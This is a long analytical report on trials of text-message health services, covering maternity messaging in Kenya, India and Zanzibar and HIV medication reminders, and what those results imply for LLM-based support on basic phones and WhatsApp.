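# What text-message health trials predict about AI support on basic phones and other low-bandwidth channels

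## How a text-message health service works and what the channel can carry

Text-message health services send people reminders, advice and encouragement, and many also answer questions. Their users include pregnant women, people on daily medicine, smokers who want to quit and people with depression. In *Don't Forget the Humble Text Message* (2024), Dobson, Whittaker and colleagues date the first published study to 2002, when young people with asthma got daily texts about their inhalers. They date the first randomised trial to 2005, for a stop-smoking service in New Zealand. Maternity services in Bangladesh, India, Tanzania and South Africa have since each passed a million subscribers, according to *Assessing exposure to Kilkari*, an analysis of the Indian service.

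In most of these services, people wrote every outgoing message in advance. Some services now use software to read incoming questions, and some use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes free text, to compose the answers. Researchers ran trials of the older services over nearly twenty years. How much those trials predict about the newer services depends on which parts of the service the AI replaces.

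### From the clinic to the nurse's call

Clinic staff offer to sign a pregnant woman up for the text-message service when she comes for a check-up. In MomConnect, South Africa's national service, a nurse first confirms the pregnancy, and the woman then registers through a menu on her phone (*Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa*). Some women drop out during registration. In *Digital health in South Africa*, Amnesty LeFevre and colleagues estimated that fixing the registration process would raise MomConnect's coverage by 12% to 19%.

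From then on, software counts the weeks and sends texts to match. MomConnect sends one to three texts a week. The Kenyan service PROMPTS sends roughly 10 to 40 a month during pregnancy, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the woman writes back that her feet are swollen and her head aches. In PROMPTS, software assigns her message an intent (what she is asking about) and a priority. A routine question gets an automatic answer. A message that looks urgent goes instead to a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. The software flags about 7% of messages as urgent, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The nurse may tell her to go to hospital, but the service can't control whether she can get there at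 night or who is on duty when she arrives.

### Channels and types of service

A standard text message (SMS) works on any mobile phone and doesn't need an internet connection. It stays in the inbox, so the user can reread it or show it to a relative.

USSD is a live menu session that the user opens on a basic phone by dialling a short code. Each screen holds up to 182 characters. *System Analysis and Design for integrated sponsored SMS/USSD Based M-Services* (Wikedzi, Sinde and McIntyre, 2014) describes USSD as much cheaper than SMS for two-way exchanges, but the phone keeps no copy of the text once the session closes. In the paper's design for a Tanzanian maternity service, the user therefore picks a topic by USSD and gets the answer by SMS.

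Automated voice calls play a recording, which suits people who cannot read. They also provide better evidence of use than texts do, because the operator's call records can show how long the user listened. WhatsApp allows longer text messages in any script but needs an internet connection, which many users of these services lack.

All four channels are low-bandwidth, meaning they carry little per exchange. A one-way service only sends messages, while a two-way service also receives and answers replies. In a hybrid service, software sends and sorts messages, and human staff answer some of them. *Perinatal depression and its impact on infant outcomes and maternal-nurse SMS communication* describes the Mobile WACh NEO pilot, which enrolled 800 pregnant women in Kenya. The pilot was a hybrid service that combined pre-programmed texts with messaging with nurses. The distinction matters for AI because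 women in a hybrid service could already ask whatever they liked.

### What fits in a message

An SMS holds 140 bytes. That is enough for 160 characters in the mobile standard's basic alphabet, which uses seven bits per character and includes unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation and a few accented letters. A single character from outside that alphabet switches the whole message to a 16-bit encoding, which lowers the limit to 70 characters. Longer messages travel in parts that the phone joins on arrival. Each part has a six-byte header recording its position and the total number of parts, which leaves room for 153 characters in the basic alphabet or 67 in the 16-bit encoding.

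| | Basic Latin alphabet | Hindi and most other non-Latin scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 160 characters | 70 characters |
| Each part of a joined message | 153 characters | 67 characters |
| A 300-character reply | 2 parts (room for 306) | 5 parts (room for 335) |

A 300-character reply could tell a woman who reports heavy bleeding to go to hospital now, what to bring and which number to call. In English, each part of a long text holds 153 characters, so the reply takes two parts. A 300-character reply in Hindi script, counting most vowel signs as separate characters, takes five parts because each holds only 67. Twilio, which sends texts for other businesses, bills by the part, so the Hindi reply costs two and a half times as much at the same price per part.

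The same thing can happen in English, where one curly quotation mark, long dash or emoji turns the two-part reply into a five-part one. LLMs often produce these characters, so anyone who connects one to SMS has to strip them out first. The standard spelling of some African languages written in Latin letters also uses characters outside the basic set, such as ɛ and ɔ in Twi and ɓ, ɗ and ƙ in Hausa. The mobile standard includes compact alphabets for Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and several other Indian languages that allow around 150 characters, but these help only where the sender's system, the network and the handset all support them.

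Parts of a long message can also arrive out of order, and if a network cannot join them, the user gets separate pieces. This is a reason to put "go to hospital now" in the first 67 characters of a safety reply.

### Delivery, delay and who holds the phone

The sender gets a status report for each text, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Looking under the hood of a hybrid two-way texting intervention* (2025) lists the possible statuses in a hybrid service for people starting HIV treatment in Malawi. "Success" meant the text had reached the handset. "Expired" meant the phone had been off or out of signal for 48 hours. "Sent" meant the outcome was unknown, and the researchers cautiously counted those texts as undelivered.

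None of these statuses shows that a person read the message. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Appropriateness of Mobile Phone Messaging-Based Message-Framing Intervention* (2025) reports that software in an Ethiopian maternity project sent about 99% of 15,288 planned texts, but only 54% of the mothers had read all the texts they received. Another 32% had read most of them. Dobson and colleagues repeat a claim that people open 95% of texts within three minutes, but their source is a web page of texting statistics from Vermont's highway safety office, which is a poor guide to how patients in rural Ethiopia treat a long series of health messages.

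Delivery delays vary a great deal by place. In a small pilot with health workers in Papua New Guinea, 30% of 792 texts arrived late and 3% never arrived (*Improving Health Worker Adherence to Malaria Treatment Guidelines in Papua New Guinea*, 2013). The typical late text took between two and three hours, and the slowest took almost two days. In Uganda, more than 85% of messages arrived within an hour of the expected time (*Evaluating the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of SupportMoms-Uganda*, 2023). An hour's delay hardly matters for an appointment reminder but might matter very much for a reply about bleeding, and the service cannot tell in advance which texts will be slow.

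A phone number also identifies a SIM card rather than a person. MomConnect lets a woman without a phone receive her messages on an acquaintance's, and in Kenya a small share of women enrolled on a partner's or neighbour's phone, according to *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (2020). If someone texts "I want to stop my tablets" from a shared phone, the software cannot check whose tablets they are. Its reply may also reach someone the patient has not told about the treatment.

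Receiving a text is free in much of the world, and a service can also pay for its users' replies, as MomConnect does. The cost then falls on whoever runs the service. Wikedzi and colleagues noted that most such services in poorer countries relied on donor money and often closed when it ended, and they proposed attaching advertisements to the health advice. *A Behavior Change Technique–Based Text Messaging Intervention for Obesity* (2026) reports that a Japanese weight-loss trial paid about 97 US dollars for 1,350 message units, or about 7 cents each. A one-way service can budget for its messages exactly, but a conversational service can't, because every extra question from a user brings another reply, which may take several message units.

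### What WhatsApp allows

WhatsApp avoids the character limits of text messages, but its owner, Meta, decides which services may run there. Since 15 January 2026, Meta has barred AI providers from WhatsApp's business platform when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function on offer, according to the terms quoted by NDTV. Meta reserves the right to decide when AI is the primary function. Meta says businesses can still use AI for defined tasks such as customer support, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*.

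Meta makes exceptions where the law requires them. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), as updated on 15 October, lists Brazil, Türkiye and the countries of the European Economic Area. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the European Commission ordered Meta in June to restore access for rival assistants until June 2029 or the end of the Commission's antitrust investigation, and that Meta said it would appeal.

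Kenya, India, Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list. In these countries, a maternity programme that sends scheduled advice and uses an LLM to answer questions about pregnancy has a good case that the AI is ancillary, but a stand-alone assistant that answers questions on any subject, including health, does not. A medical chatbot that isn't part of a programme falls somewhere in between, and its operator would depend on Meta's goodwill.

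Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026) sets further conditions for permitted services. Users must opt in. The service may write freely for 24 hours after the user's last message, but after that it may send only templates that Meta has approved. So a nurse who wants to ask on the third day whether the bleeding has stopped needs a template ready. Automated replies must come with a prompt route to further help. An email address or a web form satisfies this rule, but a woman with a danger sign (a symptom that calls for prompt care) needs far more than that. Meta also forbids health messaging where local law requires better-protected systems. Since 1 October 2026 it has charged all businesses for each reply they send, so WhatsApp, like SMS, now has a running cost per message.

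### How to read the trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who is offered the service. Without randomisation, comparing users with non-users can mislead. *Digital health in South Africa* reports that women registered with MomConnect had fewer stillbirths and other bad outcomes than women who were not, but women who complete a registration may differ in many other ways from women who do not. Researchers sometimes randomise whole clinics instead of individuals. Vatsa and colleagues randomised 40 Kenyan facilities, with 6,139 women, because PROMPTS signs women up at the clinic. Women at the same clinic resemble each other, so such a trial yields less information than one that randomises the same number of women individually, and the analysis has to allow for this.

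An intention-to-treat analysis compares people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the service. About 85% of the women invited to join PROMPTS did so. The analysis still counted the other 15% in the PROMPTS group, because dropping them would bring back the bias that randomisation removed. The result is therefore the effect of offering the service, which is usually somewhat smaller than the effect of using it.

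Trials usually report effects on test scores and scales in standard deviations (SD), which are the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the outcome. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. Women offered PROMPTS scored 0.08 SD higher on knowledge, which would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as giving birth in a clinic, many trials report an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the groups. Suppose 50 of 100 women in the control group give birth in a clinic, compared with 60 of 100 in the texting group. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1, in the control group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the texting group, so the odds ratio is 1.5. But only 20% more women in the texting group give birth in a clinic, so reading the odds ratio as "50% more likely" overstates the service's effect. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is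 close to the ratio of the two probabilities.

Software that sorts messages by urgency (triage) needs two other measures. Recall is the share of true emergencies that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are true emergencies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are emergencies, and the software flags 70 messages, including 18 of the 20. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 26%. Nurses spend time on 52 false alarms. Two women with emergencies get a routine answer, and the service may never find out, because nobody was looking at the messages the software did not flag. A developer can nearly always raise recall by flagging more messages and accepting lower precision, so neither measure is enough on its own to judge the software.

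### What carries over from fixed texts to AI

An LLM changes what a user can ask and the replies she gets, but not her phone, how much money she has or the clinic she can go to. For example, an Indian WhatsApp service sent scripted pregnancy advice in English, Hindi and Assamese, and users kept typing questions that the script could not answer. *MATRI* (2026) describes the LLM assistant that a team from Carnegie Mellon University and its Indian partners built to answer them.

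Smisha Agarwal, who directs global digital health at Johns Hopkins University, thinks large language models (LLMs) fundamentally change health messaging, which used to cover what a health system had decided a mother should know. "What the LLM really changes is the direction of conversation," she told NPR, because a woman can now ask in private about what she wants to know. If Agarwal is right, trials of fixed texts tested a different service, and their small effects don't limit what the new one could achieve. The growth of PROMPTS gives her view some support. It began as appointment reminders, but women unexpectedly wrote back, and it now receives 15,000 questions a day, up from fewer than 100.

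But those women were already leading the conversation, and nurses were answering them one at a time. AI added capacity, which is a large gain because no clinic network could hire enough nurses for 15,000 questions a day. Because women and nurses were already exchanging messages, though, trials of hybrid services are a closer precedent than Agarwal's contrast with billboards and broadcast messages implies.

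The opposing view is that factors other than the message limit what these services can achieve. Agarwal herself partly agrees, saying they work best where the health system already functions. Vatsa and colleagues report that 40% of pregnant women in Kenya miss the recommended minimum of four antenatal visits, and that visits in poorer countries often last under five minutes. Researchers on maternal deaths commonly distinguish three delays: in deciding to seek care, in reaching it, and in receiving it after arrival. A text mainly affects the first. NPR reports that almost a third of Kenya's maternal deaths are related to delays in seeking care, so even a service that eliminated those delays would not prevent most maternal deaths.

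Dobson and colleagues suspect that texts work partly just by arriving, since a glance at the screen reminds users of their goal and they don't have to respond. This is another reason to expect continuity. They favour adding LLMs to texting, but to the extent that they are right about how texts work, a better-written reminder is worth little more than a plain one, and a service that waits for the user to start a conversation could do worse.

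I find the second view stronger for illness and death, and the first stronger for knowledge, where the service mostly has to answer the user's own question.

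## Maternal and newborn messaging: what the trials changed

In large trials, maternity messaging has changed what women know and do by a few percentage points. Its effect on babies' survival is much less certain. Deaths around birth fell by nearly half in a trial in Zanzibar in 2009 and 2010, but newborn deaths did not fall measurably in a Kenyan trial a decade later that had twice as many women and let them message nurses.

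### Small gains in what women knew and did

PROMPTS is the best-tested text service already running at national scale. Field staff recruited women for its trial at antenatal clinics in eight Kenyan counties in late 2021. Interviewers phoned them near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and about nine in ten of those eligible completed each survey. The surveys measured more than two dozen outcomes, and a few would look significant by chance if tested separately, so Vatsa and colleagues combined them into six indices, five of which rose significantly.

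| Area | Effect in SD (95% interval) | Percentage outcome that moved most | Control group | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Correct answers on danger signs in pregnancy | 67% | +3.6 |
| Birth preparedness | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Reached the facility less than two hours before the birth | 25% | −2.8 |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Had the recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | +7.4 |
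| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Sang or talked to the baby many times the day before | 82% | +5.2 |
| Content of postnatal visits | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Provider discussed family planning | 53% | +7 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | +3 (not significant) |

The newborn-care index has only three parts, so it is the easiest to convert into numbers of mothers. For every 100 mothers offered PROMPTS, about five more said they had sung or talked to their baby many times the day before, and two more said they always put the baby to sleep on its back. Perhaps one more was breastfeeding exclusively, but that difference could be due to chance.

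Dividing each change by the outcome's standard deviation (SD) puts all three on one scale. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" in the control group. For singing and talking, that is √(0.82 × 0.18), or 0.38, so a change of 5.2 percentage points is about 0.14 SD. The same calculation gives about 0.11 SD for sleeping position and 0.04 SD for breastfeeding. The three average a little over 0.09 SD, close to the effect on the published index, which weights the parts somewhat differently.

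Reporting effects in standard deviations can make a small change look large. Only 3% of mothers in the control group always put the baby to sleep on its back, so a rise to 5% is almost as large in standard deviations as the change in singing and talking. One of the texts recommended this position, but 95% of the mothers offered PROMPTS still did not always use it.

Women reported all of these outcomes themselves. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the gains came almost entirely where PROMPTS had a message on the subject. It had none on cervical cancer screening, for example, and providers offered screening to 11% of women in both groups. We would expect this pattern if the texts worked, but also if women learned from them which answers to give an interviewer. The five positive results are adjusted for how women and facilities differed at the start. Without the adjustment, the estimates are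 about the same size, but only those for knowledge and newborn care stay significant after correction for testing six indices, so I would trust those two most.

The index most directly related to survival changed least. This may be partly because the percentages for danger signs cover all the women surveyed, including those who never had one, which dilutes any change among women who did. Dilution can't explain the knowledge results, though, where women in both groups correctly answered about 68% of questions on danger signs after birth and about 65% of those on danger signs in newborns. The only clear gain was in the share of women who sought care for their own danger signs after the birth, which rose by 2.1 percentage points from 14%.

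Vatsa and colleagues' figures measure the effect of being offered the messages. The effect among women who received them would be roughly a third larger, because 15% of the PROMPTS group didn't get the messages and 9% of the control group did. Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan non-profit that runs the service, puts its cost at 74 US cents per woman, so even small gains may be worth the money. But the trial tested scheduled texts, appointment reminders and the helpdesk as one package, so nobody knows how much the answers to women's questions contributed. Those answers are the part of the service that AI is now changing.

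Recorded voice calls produced similarly patchy results in India. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, randomised 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive either the national Kilkari service or nothing. Kilkari offered up to 72 weekly calls of a little over a minute each, in the voice of a "Dr Anita". The trial's main outcome, exclusive breastfeeding for the first six months, barely differed between the groups, at 10.8% with the calls and 10.4% without.

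Contraceptive use did change, with 33.7% of women in the Kilkari group having used a reversible method since the birth, compared with 30.0% in the control group. Condoms accounted for most of the difference. Family planning took up more of the calls than any other subject, and husbands often shared the phone, so some of them may have heard the advice. Repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern, because infant feeding made up 12% of the content and feeding practices hardly changed. By the end, 44% of the women had changed SIM cards and no longer received the calls, which would have weakened any effect.

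### Fewer deaths in Zanzibar, no clear change in Kenya

The hope that messaging saves newborn lives rests largely on Wired Mothers, a trial with 2,550 women at 24 clinics in Zanzibar. In *Mobile Phone Intervention Reduces Perinatal Mortality in Zanzibar*, Lund, Rasch and colleagues (2014) report 19 perinatal deaths (stillbirths plus deaths in the first week) per 1,000 births in the intervention group and 36 in the control group. The odds ratio was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.93).

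The trial tested more than texting. Women got one-way texts, their midwife's number and a small voucher to call her. The project also gave phones to midwives, and to doctors and drivers at the hospitals. Only 37% of the women owned a phone, so for many of the others the texts went to a husband, relative or friend.

For years, there was almost no other result like it. *mHealth interventions to reduce maternal and child mortality* (Bossman, Johansen and Zanaboni, 2022) reviewed 23 studies from sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, and only two had reported newborn deaths. One was Wired Mothers, which messaged mothers, and the other tested a training app for health workers. As late as February 2025, *Effectiveness of SMS-based interventions in enhancing antenatal care in developing countries* cited the fall in deaths in Wired Mothers as evidence for texting.

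The counts behind the rates are less impressive:

| | Texts and call vouchers | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Total births | 1,300 | 1,236 |
| Stillbirths | 22 | 32 |
| Deaths in the first week | 3 | 12 |
| Deaths later, up to day 42, or on an unknown date | 15 | 6 |
| All deaths | 40 | 50 |

The published result is 25 perinatal deaths in the intervention group and 44 in the control group. After the first week, more babies died in the intervention group, and by day 42 each group had lost 18 babies born alive. Counting every death, the rate was 31 per 1,000 births in the intervention group compared with 40 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine babies had no recorded date of death, and the researchers left them out of the perinatal count. If most of them were in the intervention group and died in the first week, much of the published difference would disappear.

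There are other reasons for doubt. Deaths were a secondary outcome, and more women withdrew or could not be reached (82) than there were perinatal deaths (69). Birth attendants pressed on the mother's abdomen to speed delivery in 29 control births but only 3 in the intervention group. Texts to mothers seem unlikely to have caused that difference, so the clinics may have differed in ways that randomising only 24 of them did not even out. Lund and colleagues called for confirmation from trials designed to measure deaths.

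Mobile WACh NEO was such a trial. After the pilot, its researchers randomised about 5,000 pregnant women at six Kenyan clinics to usual care or to texts from late pregnancy until six weeks after the birth. The automated texts came most often in the weeks around the birth, when they included screening questions about danger signs. First-time mothers, women with signs of depression and mothers of small or premature babies each got their own series, and mothers whose baby died got condolence messages. Women could reply free at any time, and trained nurses answered during business hours.

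The main analysis found no significant differences between the groups in outcomes including newborn deaths, hospital admissions, newborn care and the mothers' mental health, according to *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes* (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025). The research group's own announcement, *Mobile WACh NEO trial results on the impact of interactive text communication* (Global WACh, 2025), also reports no significant difference in deaths, but adds that the texts increased clinical care-seeking. It gives no figure, so the increase could be large or trivial.

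Differences between the two places may explain some of the contrast. In Zanzibar, a skilled attendant was present at 47% of births in the control group and 60% in the intervention group. In the Kenyan trial's control group, 98% of women gave birth in a health facility (Schultes, 2023, *Cofactors of neonatal mortality and hospitalization in western Kenya*), so texts encouraging women to give birth in a clinic could persuade very few more. If Wired Mothers saved lives by bringing more women to skilled care, the same messages would achieve less in Kenya today.

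### Why women who wrote more knew more but breastfed later

Peng and colleagues also examined whether women in the texting group of Mobile WACh NEO did better if they wrote more. For each extra message a woman sent per day, her knowledge rose by a further 0.39 danger signs out of eight, but her odds of starting to breastfeed within an hour of the birth were 38% lower.

One extra message a day is a large increase, since the typical woman sent about one every four days. A more realistic comparison is between a woman at the 25th percentile, who wrote once every ten days, and one at the 75th, who wrote nearly every other day. The difference in knowledge between them is about 0.14 of a danger sign.

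Neither link is good evidence of cause and effect, for the same reason that the comparison of women registered and not registered with MomConnect isn't. Access to the nurse was randomly assigned, but each woman chose how often to text. Women who want to learn are likely to ask the nurse more questions and also to listen more carefully at the clinic, so they might have learned more even without texting the nurse.

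The most likely explanation is that a difficult pregnancy leads both to more messages and to a later start to breastfeeding. A woman who is worried about her pregnancy writes more. She is also more likely to have a caesarean or a complicated birth, after which staff often take the baby away for a while. Almost all the women were in a facility during the first hour after birth, so its routines affected breastfeeding more than anything a nurse had texted weeks before. The link appeared only at the Nairobi clinics, which also suggests that local hospital practice played a part.

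The link was also strong among women classed as low-risk (odds ratio 0.42), which fits this explanation less well. But "low-risk" meant only that the woman had given birth before, did not deliver early and had no raised depression score at the start, so these women could still have had difficult deliveries. Peng and colleagues tested eleven outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and the knowledge result, with a p-value of 0.01, would not be statistically significant after a strict correction.

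I would not dismiss the breastfeeding result completely, because the Kilkari trial, which did assign calls at random, found something similar. In that trial, 68% of mothers in the Kilkari group breastfed immediately, compared with 72% in the control group. However, LeFevre and colleagues examined dozens of outcomes, and only two of the 72 calls covered early breastfeeding. In PROMPTS, 86% of women in both groups planned to breastfeed within an hour of birth. Together, these results are weak evidence of harm, but they give future trials a reason to keep measuring early breastfeeding.

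Anyone who evaluates an AI service from its message logs could make the same mistake. Comparing frequent with occasional users in Mobile WACh NEO would have suggested that the nurses taught women about danger signs and discouraged them from breastfeeding, but both conclusions could be wrong.

### From message to survival

Delays in deciding to seek care, reaching it and receiving it (the "three delays") threaten newborns as well as mothers. Before she can decide to seek care, the mother has to recognise that something is wrong. If any of these four steps fails, the earlier ones don't help.

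Women joining Mobile WACh NEO could typically name only two of the eight danger signs in newborns. A two-way service can partly make up for this, because a mother who doesn't know that fast breathing is a danger sign can still describe it to a nurse. She will do so only if she thinks it worth mentioning or gets a question about it by text at the right moment.

The evidence on whether messaging leads mothers to seek care is mixed. Global WACh reports an increase in care-seeking, but PROMPTS had no detectable effect on care-seeking for newborn danger signs: 23% of mothers in the PROMPTS group and 22% in the control group reported seeking care.

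Women in the PROMPTS trial lived about 24 minutes from their clinic on average, but three in ten had no access to a motor vehicle for getting to hospital, and only 27% could easily find 2,000 shillings (a little under 20 US dollars) if someone at home needed treatment. PROMPTS texts urged women to save for transport and pack a bag. Women offered the service named 0.13 more completed preparations than the control group's average of 1.33, a 10% gain that still left the average below two.

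Messages can also influence care a little. PROMPTS reminded women what a postnatal check-up should include, and the share who reported that the provider had examined them was about 6 percentage points higher, perhaps because they asked. But texts to mothers can't supply oxygen, antibiotics or a nurse who knows how to resuscitate a baby. PROMPTS was only half of the programme at the trial's clinics. The other half, which the researchers are evaluating separately, trained the clinics' nurses in emergency care.

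The timing of deaths limits the effect further. Schultes counted 38 newborn deaths in the control group of Mobile WACh NEO, more than half in the first two days of life. Of the 50 newborns admitted to hospital, 34 had been there since delivery. Many of the babies who died must have still been in a facility or only just left one, so their mothers had no decision to make about seeking care. Babies born early or small were at much higher risk, and a text in the last weeks of pregnancy can do little about either.

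Some invented but generous numbers show how quickly the benefit shrinks. Suppose 18 of the 38 deaths came after the second day, when most babies were at home. If texts got half of those 18 babies to a clinic in time when they would otherwise have come too late, and the clinic saved two-thirds of them, six babies would have lived, or 16% of all who died. If texts got only a quarter of the 18 there in time and the clinic saved half of those, about two would have lived.

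CHV-NEO, a newer trial from the same research group, is designed to strengthen the middle of this chain. *Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* (Ronen, Pothan and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which the community health worker who already visits a mother at home also answers her texts. The worker can come and look at the baby, and the mother gets a reminder after a referral to a clinic. But community health workers are not clinicians, and the target for a reply is 24 hours, which is a long time for a newborn with an infection. The messages therefore no longer ask mothers to describe symptoms and instead advise them to go to a facility.

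The trial compares ten clinics and their surrounding communities with ten others in Kisumu County. Its most useful result may come from a side analysis, in which clinicians will judge which delay contributed to each newborn death. Ronen and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute up to 80% of newborn and child deaths to delays in recognising illness and deciding to seek care. That share seems too high for a population where nearly every birth is in a facility and half the newborn deaths occur within two days. If the true share in Kisumu is much lower, better messages could prevent far fewer deaths. A copy of the trial's registry record on Decentrialz, updated on 11 December 2025, still listed the trial as recruiting.

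### What a null result rules out

Newborn deaths are so rare that most trials are too small to show whether a service prevents them. Schultes reports 15.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in the control group, so a group of 2,500 women can expect about 38 deaths. A service that prevented a fifth of them would save about eight babies. But two groups of this size with exactly the same risk would typically differ by eight or nine deaths by chance. A trial with 2,500 women in each group would therefore detect a true 20% reduction only about one time in seven.

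For a trial that size to have the usual 80% chance of a significant result, the service would have to prevent more than half of all newborn deaths. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 23,000 women in each group, and more if researchers randomised clinics. CHV-NEO is larger than Mobile WACh NEO, with 7,200 pregnancies, but its researchers designed it to detect a fall from 21.0 to 10.3 deaths per 1,000, which is also about half. An effect that large would be very surprising, because so much else has to go right for a text to save a life. CHV-NEO will most likely produce another null result on deaths, whether or not the service works.

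Trials of the necessary size are possible. *Effectiveness of a home based counselling strategy on neonatal care and survival* (2015) reports on one in rural southern Tanzania, where volunteers visited women at home during pregnancy and after the birth. With about 24,000 births in each group, the researchers found no effect on newborn survival. The odds ratio was 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.2, which makes a reduction of more than a tenth unlikely. Only 41% of mothers received a visit after the birth, so the trial tested the programme as it actually ran. The result is still sobering for texting, because home visitors could see the baby, which isn't possible by text.

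Mobile WACh NEO makes it unlikely that texting halves newborn deaths where almost all women already give birth in a facility, so the Zanzibar result is no longer a good basis for predicting that it will. A reduction of a tenth or a fifth remains possible, as does no effect or a small increase. In a country with at least 30,000 newborn deaths a year, even a reduction of a tenth would save about 3,000 lives. Peng and colleagues report that 1.8% of babies in the texting group died, and Schultes reports 1.5% for the control group, but the two analyses selected mothers differently and the difference could easily be due to chance.

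There is no obvious reason to expect that an LLM that answered as well as the nurses in Mobile WACh NEO would prevent more deaths than they did. It could reply at night, when the nurses were off duty, but the trial did not test whether instant replies at night save babies, and a trial of 5,000 women would probably be too small to detect an effect.

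## Medication and appointment reminders: what the trials changed

If texting works anywhere, it should work for reminders to take a tablet. The patient already has a diagnosis and a prescription and has only one small thing to do, so a reminder can affect the outcome more directly than a text meant to save a newborn. The first trials suggested that reminders worked, but later trials have been less encouraging. Reminders bring some refills and clinic visits forward by a few days, but it is much less clear that they change how much medicine people take over a year, or how healthy they are.

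### Two Kenyan trials that raised hopes

HIV treatment suppresses the virus only while people keep taking it, so HIV clinics were an obvious place to test reminders. *The HAART cell phone adherence trial (WelTel Kenya1)* (Lester, Mills and colleagues, 2009) sets out the plan for the best-known trial, which randomised 538 Kenyan adults, 273 of them to a weekly text reading "Mambo?", Swahili for "How are you?". Patients had 48 hours to answer "sawa" (okay) or "shida" (a problem). *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention* describes the same routine for a later trial in pregnant women. Clinic staff phoned anyone who reported a problem or did not reply. The text never mentioned HIV or tablets, so it was more a weekly check-in than a reminder.

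Lester's team published the results in *The Lancet* in 2010. In the texting group, 62% of patients reported taking more than 95% of their doses, compared with 50% in the control group. Blood tests showed that the virus was suppressed in 57% of the texting group and 48% of the control group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. *A workshop report on HIV mHealth synergy and strategy meeting* describes WelTel as the first randomised trial to show that mobile phones could help suppress the virus. Researchers and funders met in Nairobi in May 2011 to plan how to expand such services.

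In a 2011 paper in *AIDS*, Cristian Pop-Eleches and colleagues tested simpler reminders that needed no reply. They randomised about 430 Kenyan adults who had recently started HIV treatment to a control group or to one of four kinds of text: short or long, daily or weekly. Each patient's pill bottle had an electronic cap that recorded every opening. Over 48 weeks, 53% of those who got weekly texts took at least 90% of their doses by this measure, compared with 40% of the control group. Daily texts made no clear difference, and longer, more encouraging messages did no better than short ones.

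Patients can open a pill bottle without swallowing a tablet, but it is harder to fake the openings that a bottle cap records than to mislead an interviewer. The two trials therefore seemed to support each other strongly, although they had tested quite different things.

### Reported adherence, measured adherence and the virus itself

Sun, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of mHealth on Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy*, pooled eight trials, six of which used SMS, with 2,163 people in total. Texting raised the odds of good adherence by a factor of 1.76 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.89). If half of a control group took their tablets reliably, about 64% of the texting group would.

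That is a large effect, but it rests on weak measures. When a trial had measured adherence in several ways, Sun and colleagues prioritised patients' own reports. As in the PROMPTS trial, the texts may have changed people's answers as well as their behaviour. Only two trials reported the amount of virus in the blood, too few to pool.

A much larger review, *Effectiveness of Digital Health Interventions for Improving Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, July 2026), covered 64 trials with 22,286 people, including 27 trials of SMS, and reported each measure separately. The table gives its results for SMS alone. The risk ratio is the percentage of people with a given outcome among those who received texts, divided by the percentage among those who did not, adjusted for how the trials were combined.

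| Outcome | Trials (people) | Usual care | With SMS | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good adherence, reported by the patient | 11 (3,214) | 62% | 72% | 1.23 (1.09 to 1.38) |
| Good adherence, measured by staff or a device | 7 (1,999) | 39% | 44% | 1.22 (0.91 to 1.65) |
| Still in care | 15 (9,943) | 63% | 70% | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.19) |
| Virus suppressed | 7 (1,661) | 64% | 70% | 1.08 (0.97 to 1.20) |

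Only the patients' own reports show a statistically significant benefit. The risk ratios for reported and measured adherence are almost identical, but the measured result is far less precise, so the difference in significance doesn't show that patients exaggerated. Liu and colleagues also suspect that small trials with disappointing measurements went unpublished, which would make the measured effect look better than it is.

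For viral suppression, the SMS trials are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a 20% gain. When Liu and colleagues combined all types of digital service, including apps and phone calls, they got a smaller but significant risk ratio of 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07), or roughly three more people with suppressed virus for every 100 offered a service. (Their summary table seems to have swapped the two groups' totals for this outcome, but the rows for each type of service point the right way.)

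The reviewers also ran a trial sequential analysis. Repeating a meta-analysis each time a new trial appears raises the chance of a false positive, so this method sets a stricter threshold while the evidence is thin and estimates how many participants a firm answer requires. For all digital services together, the evidence met the stricter threshold on reported adherence and viral suppression. The evidence on staying in care did not meet it, and the analysis suggested that more trials of the same kind would be unlikely to find the effect being tested for.

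A result that passes the test is unlikely to be due to chance, but biased measurement could still explain it. Liu and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for reported adherence and very low for suppression. They also calculated that a new SMS trial would probably find an effect on reported adherence somewhere between a 14% reduction and a 75% increase, so a clinic that copies one of these services can't count on the average result.

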